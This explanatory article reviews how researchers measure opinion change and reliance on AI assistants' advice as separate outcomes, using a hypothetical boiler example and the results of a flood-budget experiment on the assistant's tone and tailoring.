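# Persuasion and reliance on AI advice: whether changed opinions and followed advice have different causes

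## What is the difference between being persuaded by an AI and relying on its advice?

A conversation with an AI assistant (a chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude) can change what a person thinks, what the person does, or both. Researchers call a change of opinion persuasion and following the assistant's advice reliance. Social psychologists have mostly studied persuasion, while researchers in decision-making and automation have studied reliance. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, recorded both outcomes in the same participants. They concluded that the two have different causes, and suggested that decisions may depend more on who the user is than on the assistant's style. Testing that idea requires separating the two outcomes, which is difficult.

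Four hypothetical homeowners have the same ageing boiler, and a heating engineer has told each of them to replace it. Each asks an AI assistant for a second opinion, and it recommends a repair to all four, arguing that the fault lies in one cheap part and that a new boiler would take many years to pay for itself. The arguments convince Ana, and she orders the repair. They also convince Ben, but he replaces the boiler because he has already put down a deposit on a new one. Carla can't really judge the arguments, and she still leans slightly toward the engineer's opinion, as she did before. But she orders the repair because the assistant has been right about her car and her taxes, and she has got used to following its recommendations. Dev finds the arguments unconvincing and replaces the boiler.

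A questionnaire about boilers would put Ana together with Ben. The invoices would put her together with Carla.

### The terms

Ana and Ben were persuaded. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, where an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. Experiments with AI usually count changes in beliefs as persuasion too, and they measure opinion change, the difference between a person's answers before and after the conversation.

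Ana and Carla both relied on the AI's advice. Yazan and colleagues define reliance as following the AI's advice in a decision. Their definition leaves out motive, which is useful here because the invoices don't record motives. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also treat reliance as observable behaviour, but they warn against inferring too much from agreement alone. A fifth homeowner who had always meant to repair the boiler would end up with the same invoice as Ana, even though the assistant hadn't influenced the decision. This is a good reason to ask for a decision both before and after the advice.

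Deference is a kind of reliance in which a person follows advice because of who gives it, without being convinced by the reasons. Carla deferred to the assistant. Ana relied on it just as much, but she did not defer, because she would have ordered the repair even if she had read the same arguments in an unsigned leaflet.

Deference comes in degrees. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses a strong form, "preemption", in which the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. For example, a doctor adopts the system's diagnosis and stops consulting her own medical reasoning. Lange prefers a weaker form, in which the user treats the output as one reason among others. But the strong form isn't necessarily a mistake. If a system reliably outperforms the user, mixing the user's judgment back in may only make the result less accurate.

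Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice (rejecting correct advice is under-reliance). If the boiler has a cracked heat exchanger that the assistant's answer overlooked, then Ana and Carla both overrelied, even though Ana had good-sounding reasons. Overreliance requires a correct answer to compare the advice with. If researchers ask participants how much a city should spend on a fictional flood risk, without building in a right answer, they can count who followed the advice but can't say who was wrong to follow it.

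Another outcome is a persuaded action, which is something a person does because an AI urged it, without having asked for advice. Suppose that, halfway through the boiler conversation, the assistant urges Ben to sign a petition against a ban on gas heating, and he signs. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI advisors, helps distinguish this from following advice. It defines advice as communication that guides a person's action in the context of a decision or problem. Ben had a decision to make about his boiler, but none about a petition until the assistant brought it up.

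Many papers use "reliance" and "deference" interchangeably. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) puts them on a single scale, from "instrumental reliance" to "near-total deference", and cites an experiment on people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny as evidence of the harm deference does. Yazan and colleagues define reliance without regard to motive, but then describe participants who switched their decisions as having deferred to the assistant. Their assistant gave arguments, though, and a participant convinced by those arguments was in Ana's position. Counting switched decisions doesn't separate people like her from people like Carla. This loose usage is a problem when the question is *why* people follow advice, because "defer" already implies an answer.

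### Two lines of research and what they measure

By the 1970s, psychologists studying attitude change had found that nearly every variable they tested increased persuasion in some situations, decreased it in others and had no effect in the rest. Even attributing a message to an expert, which should make it more persuasive, sometimes made it less so. Petty and Cacioppo built the Elaboration Likelihood Model to explain these conflicting results.

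Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean careful thinking about the arguments in a message. They assume that people want to hold correct attitudes, but they argue that how much a person thinks depends on motivation (does the topic matter to me?) and ability (do I know enough to follow this, and am I distracted?). When both are high, the person takes the "central route" and weighs the merits of the arguments. When either is low, the person tends to take the "peripheral route" and judges the message by a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum. In Petty and Cacioppo's example, a treasury secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system, while another favours the plan because he finds the secretary credible.

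In the model, the same variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much people think about the arguments and in which direction. A friendly tone might win over a user who is barely reading and distract one who is reading closely, so the model doesn't predict a single effect of friendliness on persuasion. A fairly definite prediction of the model is that attitude changes from the central route should last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than changes from the peripheral route.

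The peripheral route also complicates Carla's case. Suppose she had come to *believe* in the repair purely because the assistant recommended it. This would count as persuasion, because her opinion would have changed, and also as deference, because her order would still rest on the source. A before-and-after rating shows whether an opinion changed, but not whether reasons or the source changed it.

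Research in this tradition treats attitude as the outcome, and attitude may or may not predict behaviour. Petty and Cacioppo name doubts about that link as one of two main causes of the field's decline after the 1960s. Some researchers saw no reason to study attitudes if they didn't influence behaviour.

Research on advice instead studies decisions, usually through the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" forms a first judgment, receives an advisor's opinion and then makes the final decision. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the early literature. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) extended that review with 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. In a typical laboratory study, participants answer some quantitative questions, see an anonymous peer's answers and revise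 their own. The most studied outcome is advice utilization, or how far people follow the advice, which 68.5% of the reviewed articles examined. Experiments on AI advice use the same procedure with a machine as the advisor.

Kämmer and colleagues point out that participants in most of these laboratory studies don't choose whether to receive advice. So asking for advice can't be the whole difference between reliance and persuaded action. But unlike Ben with his petition, the participants already have a decision to make.

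In the classic version of this setting, a judge might estimate the distance between two cities, then revise the estimate after receiving advice. The revised estimate is both the judge's opinion and the judge's decision, so the task can't show one changing without the other. To distinguish persuasion from reliance, researchers have to ask people separately what they think and what they choose.

Research on automation came to the subject of reliance through accidents. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. This is a clear case of reliance without persuasion, because nobody had argued the crew into trusting the system. Lee and See also describe the opposite failure, in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.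 They call these failures misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to overreliance and under-reliance.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Often they don't. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore see trust as guiding reliance without fully determining it. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may also have to rely on a system they don't much trust. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) mentions a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label but did not rely on it any less.

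Research on persuasion and research on reliance concern different outcomes, but both treat trust, or something close to it, as a substitute for an evaluation that the person can't carry out. Petty and Cacioppo expect people who can't weigh the arguments to go by the credibility of the source. Lee and See expect trust to guide reliance most when the automation is too complex to understand completely. Before their experiment, Yazan and colleagues reasoned that if persuasion and reliance both depend on trust, whatever affects one might also affect the other. A finding that different factors affect them is therefore surprising.

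### The assistant's side and the user's side

Agent-side factors are features of the assistant that a designer can set, such as its tone, how far it tailors answers to the user, how much information those answers contain, and the instructions in its prompt. Person-side factors are characteristics of the user, such as prior trust in AI, personality, or AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work). Persuasion researchers have long used a similar division, sorting variables into source, message, recipient and channel, and *Advice from artificial intelligence* sorts them into characteristics of the advisor, the decision-maker and the environment.

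The environment and trust don't fit neatly into the division between person and assistant. The environment, which includes the stakes and the difficulty of the task, belongs to neither, so two experiments with different stakes can find different effects of the same friendly tone and both be right. Users bring some trust to the conversation, but the assistant may raise or lower it as they talk, so a questionnaire at the end measures the user's initial trust and the assistant's effect on it together.

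With the factors sorted this way, the claim that persuasion and reliance have different drivers makes four predictions:

| | Opinion change (persuasion) | Following the advice (reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-side factors** (tone, tailoring, information, prompt) | Clear effect | Little or no effect |
| **Person-side factors** (prior trust, AI literacy, personality) | Little or no effect | Clear effect |

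Evidence that users differ reliably in how far an assistant moves their opinions would count against this simplest version of the claim. So would evidence that a change to the assistant makes people follow its advice more or less often. A weaker version, that a given factor affects the two outcomes by different amounts, could still be true despite such findings.

The two rows also call for different kinds of evidence. An experimenter can randomly assign people a friendly or a neutral assistant to measure the effect of tone. Because experimenters can't randomly assign personality, evidence in the lower row will mostly consist of correlations, and a trait that predicts reliance may only be correlated with the actual cause.

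### Why a test of opinions may not be enough

If decisions track opinions, developers can easily check an assistant's influence by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. If they don't, an assistant could pass that check even though many people do what it recommends. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) raises the same concern about persuaded action. Across the versions of the conversation it compares, effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour, so earlier findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to what people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures changes in belief separately from behaviour that the AI elicits.

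The remedies would differ as well. If an assistant's style mostly moves opinions and users' own characteristics mostly decide whether they follow advice, then making the style less persuasive would do little for people who follow bad advice. Teaching or warning the users would look like the better bet. (Measuring only decisions has its own blind spot. Ben's invoice shows no influence at all, yet he now holds a different view of boilers, and he may act on it next time.)

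Records of real conversations can't replace experiments here. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. They counted a user as accepting an answer if the user went on without visibly checking or challenging it, even without expressing agreement. They acknowledge that such records reveal little about people's private beliefs or later decisions. For example, Ana, Ben and Carla could all have sent the same reply, asking what the spare part costs.

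## How can one experiment measure both?

An experimenter can tell the four homeowners apart by asking each the same two questions before and after they talk to the assistant. The first is about their opinion (from 0 to 100, how sensible is it to repair this boiler?) and the second is about their decision (repair or replace?). Ana changes both answers, Ben only the first, Carla only the second and Dev neither.

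Experiments on AI advice rarely measure both changed opinions and followed advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made decisions and also answered questionnaires about things like trust, mental effort and enjoyment. None of the measures listed in the review is a change of opinion about the question being decided. The closest measure is usually confidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, recorded both switched answers and changes in confidence as participants made 50 predictions with AI advice. But a person can become more or less confident in an answer without changing their mind about what the answer is.

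*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses an experiment that came closer to measuring both. In that experiment, Fogliato and colleagues showed participants a defendant's profile and an AI's recommendation, then asked for the probability that the defendant would be re-arrested and for a yes-or-no prediction. The probabilities didn't correspond to the predictions in any uniform way, so an experimenter who had collected only one couldn't have worked out the other.

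### Opinion change

The basic measure of persuasion is a subtraction:

opinion change = rating after − rating before

If Ben's rating of the repair goes from 30 to 55, his opinion has changed by 25 points. Many questionnaires use a 7-point scale instead. One step on it covers about 17 points of the 0–100 scale, so someone whose opinion moves by 10 points may well choose the same answer both times.

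Ratings also drift when nobody is trying to change them, because people reconsider or forget what they said the first time. Experimenters therefore add a control group and subtract its change:

effect = change with the assistant − change in the control group

If the average rating rises from 30 to 45 among people who talk to the assistant and from 30 to 33 among people who don't, the effect is 15 − 3 = 12 points.

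The average change in opinion can be zero even when everyone's opinion changed. This would happen if an assistant moved half of its users up by 20 points and annoyed the other half into moving down by 20. The wording of the question matters too. In the flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in the experts' assessment, but their decision was about a budget. A participant could lose some confidence in the experts and still think the budget worth approving.

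### Switched decisions

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. But it also counts people who would have made the same choice without the advice. Suppose an assistant recommends a repair to 100 homeowners, of whom 40 already wanted a repair and 60 wanted a new boiler. If 24 of the 60 switch to a repair and everyone else sticks to their first choice, the agreement rate is 64%, even though only 24 people changed their choice.

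The switch rate leaves out the people who agreed from the start:

switch rate = people who change their decision to match the advice / people who first disagreed with it

Here it is 24/60, or 40%. Guo and colleagues define reliance similarly, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They argue that the level of reliance can't be defined when the two are the same.

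The switch rate doesn't require a correct answer, so researchers can use it for questions of taste or policy, but it can't show whether those 24 homeowners were wise to switch.

The switch rate also counts all switches equally, whether a person was torn between the options or gave up a firm conviction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own. A high switch rate may therefore mean only that the task left people unsure.

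### Good and bad reliance

Where a correct answer exists, researchers can separate good switches from bad ones, but they disagree about which cases to count. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice, and keeps it. About half of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed take a "traditional" view, under which this counts as overreliance. An equally large group takes an "appropriateness" view, which leaves the case out because nothing suggests the AI influenced the decision.

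The appropriateness view uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the advice when they start out wrong and the advice is correct. If 15 of 20 such people switch, the rate is 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share of people who keep their answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. If 4 of 10 such people do, the rate is 0.4. If everyone always followed the advice, relative AI reliance would be 1 and relative self-reliance would be 0.

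Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally to judging reliance by whether the AI happened to be right on each occasion. Someone who follows an adviser that is right nine times out of ten will occasionally follow a wrong answer, without having relied on the adviser too much. So they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks whichever recommendation, the person's own or the AI's, has the better expected payoff. They say people over-rely if they follow the AI more often than this decision-maker would.

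But following the AI the right number of times isn't enough either. Suppose a participant and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on six of them, and a perfectly careful reader could tell which six. That reader would score 10, while someone who always followed the AI would score 6. The participant follows the AI six times, which is the right number, but the AI is wrong on two of those questions. She keeps her own answer on the other four and is right on two of them. Her score is 4 + 2 = 6, the same as if she had always followed the AI.

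Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. They divide each by the possible improvement, here 10 − 6 = 4 points. The participant's reliance loss is 0/4 = 0 and her discrimination loss is 4/4 = 1. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

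A switch rate alone doesn't measure harm. If a friendlier assistant raises the rate from 40% to 50%, its users may be making worse decisions, better ones, or equally good ones.

### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure partial reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives an example. A participant estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, receives the advice that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is 50/100 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the participant had ignored the advice and 1 if the participant had adopted it outright. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix. That version would give 2 here, and it would divide by zero whenever somebody ignored the advice.)

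The measure is common, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples. But the weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It is also hard to interpret when a participant overshoots the advice, as with an answer of 520 km, which gives a weight of 1.2. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* sets weights above 1 to 1, while *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* discards answers outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, which were about 3% of its cases.

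A bigger worry is that averages can hide differences between people. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3. That mean could arise if everyone moved about 30% of the way towards the advice, or if 30% of people adopted it completely and the other 70% ignored it. These two patterns would need quite different explanations.

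Weight of advice is calculated from numerical estimates, so an experimenter would have to add a choice to separate opinion from decision. For example, a homeowner could estimate what the repaired boiler will cost over ten years, hear the assistant's figure, revise the estimate, and then decide whether to order the repair.

### Wrong answers and checking

Researchers can also plant errors and count how many people accept them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The measure is simple:

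agreement with wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

A participant who goes along with two of the three wrong answers scores 67%. This score measures overreliance directly, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the mistakes. The chatbot's answer was on the page by default, so there is no record of what participants would have answered alone. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The correct answer was a particular tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Some people might well have chosen the mosquito without any help, and a group without a chatbot would show how many.

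Planted errors also have to be the right difficulty. Before their main experiment on everyday decisions, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested two kinds of error on 21 people. Six of them noticed when a response broke one of the task's requirements, such as having a smart lock installed within a week. Only one noticed when a response contradicted its own source. If almost nobody catches an error, every version of an assistant will appear to produce the same reliance, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. Zheng and colleagues then counted how often participants accepted a response unchanged.

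Another sign of reliance is whether people check the answer elsewhere:

checking rate = answers checked / answers received

Someone who looks up two of six answers has a checking rate of 33%. Earlier researchers asked participants whether they used other sources, which gave noisy data. *The Decision to Verify* instead used a browser extension that recorded the web addresses participants visited. Even a perfect log wouldn't show whether someone didn't check because they trusted the chatbot, already knew the answer or didn't care. People can also check an answer and still follow it, or distrust an answer without looking it up.

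### Choices with something at stake

Participants can tick "repair" in a survey without paying for a repair, so a stated choice is weaker evidence of reliance than one they must pay for or put their name to.

Experiments differ in what participants stand to lose by following bad advice. In their puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues paid participants according to how many answers they got right, so following bad advice cost them money. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants received £0.10 for each question they answered, right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues promised £0.20 for careful answers but paid it to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. The flood-budget experiment asked participants to state a decision about a fictional city.

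When a question has no correct answer, researchers can't pay people for being correct. They can still give the choice consequences, for instance by letting participants divide real money between charities or asking them to sign a real petition.

### Three reasons to switch

Suppose an assistant argues for a repair and recommends one, and of the people who had chosen a new boiler, 40% switch. Besides people like Ana and people like Carla, this 40% may include some who are just doing what the experimenter seems to want. They have all been asked the same question before and after talking to an assistant that argued for one side, so they may think the experimenter expects a new answer.

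Researchers can make the experiment's purpose less obvious. Zheng and colleagues, for example, never mentioned errors in their instructions. But repeating the question still gives participants a hint.

Adding an opinion rating helps, because someone who switches their decision without changing their opinion probably wasn't convinced. But an obliging participant can change the rating as easily as the decision, and researchers can't use the rating to separate the influence of the reasons from that of the source.

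### Separating reasons from the recommendation

An experiment can avoid this problem by varying what the assistant provides. One group gets reasons without a recommendation, another gets a recommendation without reasons, a third gets both, and a fourth gets neither. A fifth group decides twice without an assistant.

Several experiments contain parts of this design. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy didn't change. So explanations can make people more likely to follow a recommendation without helping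 them judge it.

Cohen and colleagues had 27 participants solve a puzzle alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on the five-point scale after the explanation. The answer seems to have changed people's decisions, while the explanation changed how they felt about them. But the explanation always came last, so it could only influence people whom the answer hadn't already persuaded. The same team also got a different result in a separate experiment with LSAT questions, where accuracy was 72.5% with the AI's explanation and 48.5% with only its answer. Verbal explanations may be more useful for verbal problems.

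Neither team tested reasons without a recommendation. Yazan and colleagues came close in the flood-budget experiment, where they instructed their assistant to argue against the experts without recommending a course of action. But every participant in that experiment received reasons, so it can't show what a recommendation would have done alone.

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 homeowners all initially choose a new boiler and are randomly assigned to five groups of 200. "Neutral chat" means the assistant explains how boilers work and takes no side.

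| Group (invented data) | Switched to a repair | Rise in rating of the repair (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant, decides twice | 5% | 1 |
| Neutral chat | 8% | 2 |
| Recommendation only | 24% | 4 |
| Reasons only | 28% | 14 |
| Reasons and recommendation | 40% | 15 |

In the top row, 5% of people change their decision merely because someone asks again. A neutral chat with an assistant about boilers adds 3 points. Compared with that chat, reasons alone raise switching by 20 points and the rating by 12. A bare recommendation raises switching by 16 points but the rating by only 2, so most of the people who switch because of it are more like Carla than Ana.

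The last two rows are the most informative. Adding a recommendation to the same reasons raises switching from 28% to 40% but barely changes the rating. The reasons can't explain the extra 12 points, because both groups heard them. An experiment with only the conditions in the first and last rows would have found a 35-point rise in switching and a 14-point rise in opinion, but it couldn't have shown how much of either rise came from the reasons and how much from the recommendation.

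With 200 people in each group of this invented example, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-point difference runs from about 3 to 21 points, so an experiment half this size could easily miss the difference. Because the design compares groups, it can estimate how many of the 80 people who switched in the last row would have done so without the recommendation, but it can't identify which ones.

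*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two explanations of why people discount advice. One is that people know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. If so, adding reasons to a recommendation should make people follow it more. The other is that people anchor on their first answer and think too little about the advice, in which case adding reasons should have less effect.

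Participants who hear three arguments for a repair can also guess what the assistant would recommend, so the experimenter should ask them afterwards what they thought it would recommend. Reasons may also influence people who don't weigh them. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw a heatmap that supposedly highlighted the important words but was random. Lai and Tan ranked the verdict with the random heatmap above the verdict alone, both for accuracy and for how often people accepted it. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's idea that the mere presence of arguments can serve as a cue. Adding a group that receives irrelevant or empty reasons would show how much of the 20-point effect comes from the content of the real reasons.

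That leaves the bare recommendation, which may work through deference to the assistant or through a wish to please the experimenter. An experiment can separate the two by printing the same recommendation on an unsigned leaflet for some participants. The leaflet should hint at changing one's answer about as strongly, but it gives people no assistant to defer to. If 14% switch after reading the leaflet and 24% after hearing the recommendation from the assistant, the 10-point difference comes from the source. The experiment can also attach money to the decision, because people who switched only to please the experimenter should be less willing to do so when it could cost them money.

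In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants saw how several advisers decided and reasoned, then chose which of them, if any, to consult on new tasks, to let draft a message or to let act on their behalf. They chose without seeing how the advisers would respond, so the reasons in those responses can't have convinced them, although reasons they had seen earlier might have won their trust.

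### The choice of task

In a fictional task, such as deciding on flood barriers for an invented city, nobody starts with an opinion, so differences in prior knowledge can't explain the results. But the decision doesn't affect participants' lives, and an opinion formed five minutes ago may be easy to change. With a familiar task, such as choosing an apartment, people bring real preferences and some ability to judge the advice. But they also differ more from one another, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

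Raees and Papangelis criticize the tasks in the experiments they reviewed. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. They think such experiments may not capture how people rely on AI when the decision matters to them. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a separate review of the participants and tasks in this research.

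Using a task with a correct answer is the only way to measure overreliance, but a plain factual question doesn't separate changed opinions from followed advice. Someone who comes to believe that Suriname has the most forest per person will also choose Suriname. Asking for a probability and then a decision, as in the re-arrest experiment, avoids this problem. In the boiler example, participants could estimate the chance that a repair lasts five years and then choose, and the experimenter would know from service records what had happened to similar boilers.

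Experimenters also have to decide how often the assistant is wrong. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI erred on four out of ten, and the chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* erred on half. These high error rates produce enough errors to count. But people who notice that an assistant is wrong half the time may stop following it, so the rates at which people follow advice in such experiments don't apply to more accurate assistants.

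### The order of the questions

To measure whether people switch, an experimenter has to ask for a first decision, and making that decision may change what they do next. Someone who has committed to a new boiler may be reluctant to back down. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking some participants for a prediction before showing them the AI's recommendation, and showing others the recommendation straight away. They found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo and colleagues think that conclusion should be re-examined because the two versions had different baselines. An experimenter worried about commitment can skip the first decision for a random half of each group and compare only the final choices.

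The opinion rating and the decision can also influence each other. A participant who has just rated the repair at 70 out of 100 may feel silly choosing a new boiler, and one who has already chosen the repair may rate it higher to justify the choice. Either way, the two outcomes will look more closely linked than they would outside the laboratory. Randomizing the order shows how large this effect is, and putting an unrelated task between the two questions should reduce it.

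The hardest measure to time is trust. It can't replace a measure of behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that participants accepted more responses unchanged when the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions, although their general trust in it was no higher. But researchers still need to measure trust to learn why people follow advice, and they often do so at the end of the experiment. By then, participants who followed the assistant have a reason to call it trustworthy, since few people like to think they took advice from a source they don't trust. Trust and reliance could then be correlated even if trust had no influence on the decision. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the decision in the flood-budget experiment, and they acknowledge that their results can't establish it as the mechanism.

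Asking about trust just before the conversation ensures that the conversation can't have affected the answers, but it may put people on their guard. It is safer to ask several days earlier, among other questions about technology. To find out whether the assistant changes trust, the experimenter can ask a random half of the participants again between the conversation and the decision. Comparing the two halves' decisions then shows whether the extra question affected what people chose.

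## What happened when tone and tailoring were tested on both outcomes?

Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's tone and whether it tailored its answers to the user in the flood-budget experiment, and measured both opinions and decisions. The revised paper covers 407 adults in the United Kingdom, while an earlier version with 380 gave a different result for AI literacy.

### The flood budget

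Participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that expects worse flooding as the climate changes. The city is considering StormShield, a system of flood barriers that adjust automatically when sensors predict a sudden change in water level. Experts have assessed the project, identified its risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services.

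Each participant then said whether they would approve the recommended budget as it stood, and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. At this point 291 of the 407 approved the budget, and average confidence was 67.

Participants then talked to the assistant, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers had written its counterarguments in advance, saying that the experts had exaggerated the risks and that the budget was too high. These were opinions about an invented project, so nobody could check them against facts. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments and was instructed not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. Participants worked through a list of set questions, could add their own, and then gave their decision and confidence again.

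Between 100 and 103 people talked to each of four versions of the assistant. The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis that the neutral versions left out. Half of the versions used contextualization, which means framing an answer in terms of the user's own work, studies or hobbies without changing the argument. For a nurse, the assistant might compare an oversized risk budget to keeping a whole ward empty in case of an outbreak.

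Participants noticed both the warm tone and the tailoring. On 7-point scales, they rated the warm assistants 5.4 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.5. They rated the tailored assistants 5.6 for using their background and the others 3.9. But tailoring also made the neutral assistant seem warmer, raising its warmth rating from 4.2 to 4.7.

### Confidence in the experts

Since the assistant argued against the experts, the researchers measured persuasion as the fall in people's confidence in them.

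| Assistant | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 (6.7 to 16.3) |
| Neutral, tailored | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 (−0.2 to 9.0) |
| Warm, not tailored | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) |
| Warm, tailored | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 (3.5 to 12.9) |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone cut the effect by more than half, leaving an average change that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding both restored much of the effect.

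This pattern is a crossover interaction, in which the effect of one feature reverses depending on the other. When answers weren't tailored, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by 7.5 points, from 11.5 to 4.0. When answers were tailored, warmth increased it by 3.8 points, from 4.4 to 8.2. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 3.8 − (−7.5) = 11.3 points. The researchers' main statistical model, which adjusts for trust, personality, AI literacy and how often people use chatbots, gives almost the same figure. The standardized estimate, which can be compared with those for predictors measured in other units, is β = .203 (p = .017). If there were no interaction, fewer than 2% of such experiments would produce one this large.

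An analysis of only the average effects would have missed this. Warmth made a difference of only about 2 points when averaged over tailored and untailored answers, and so did tailoring when averaged over the two tones. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

There is stronger evidence that warmth or tailoring alone reduces persuasion than that adding the other raises it again. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the assistant was 7.7 points less persuasive with warmth alone (p = .022) and 7.6 points less persuasive with tailoring alone (p = .025). Adding the missing cue to either assistant raised persuasion by about 4 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. The assistant with both cues was slightly less persuasive than the plain one, but this difference was not significant either. So there is no sign that any combination of tone and tailoring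 is more persuasive than plain arguments.

The crossover needs replicating. The researchers calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of β = .24 or more, but the one they found was smaller. When a sample is a little too small for the effect being studied, statistically significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. The interaction accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in opinion change that the other predictors left unexplained. Within each condition, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 24 points, far more than the differences between the conditions' averages.

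### The decision about the budget

The assistant never told anyone to reject the budget, but it argued that the budget was too high, so the researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following its advice. Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 166 (57%) switched to rejection. Of the 116 who had first rejected it, only 11 (9.5%) switched to approval. Support for the budget fell from 71% of participants to 33%.

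The switch rate was similar across the four assistants. It was 60% with the plain assistant, 54% with tailoring alone, 58% with warmth alone and 56% with both. Each condition had about 70 initial approvers, so the highest and lowest rates differ by about four people. Warmth (β = −.042, p = .607), tailoring (β = −.011, p = .900) and their interaction (β = .081, p = .438) had no detectable effect in the statistical model, although the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest one.

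The swing is surprisingly large compared with the changes in confidence. After the conversation, two-thirds of participants rejected the experts' budget, even though average confidence in the experts was still 60 out of 100, possibly because people can respect an evaluation and still find the price too high. Some may also have switched just because the researchers asked again, and without a control group the experiment can't show how much of the 57% is due to the assistant. This doesn't affect the comparison between the four assistants, since everyone answered the questions twice.

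### Who switched

Two participant characteristics did predict whether people followed the advice. One was AI literacy. Participants rated their familiarity with seven terms, including "prompt", "token", "hallucination" and "retrieval-augmented generation", from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.3. People who rated themselves higher were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation (β = .176, p = .008). Going by the model's coefficients, one extra point of literacy would raise a typical approver's chance of switching from about 57% to about 66%. Literacy did not significantly predict how far people's confidence in the experts fell (β = .082, p = .219).

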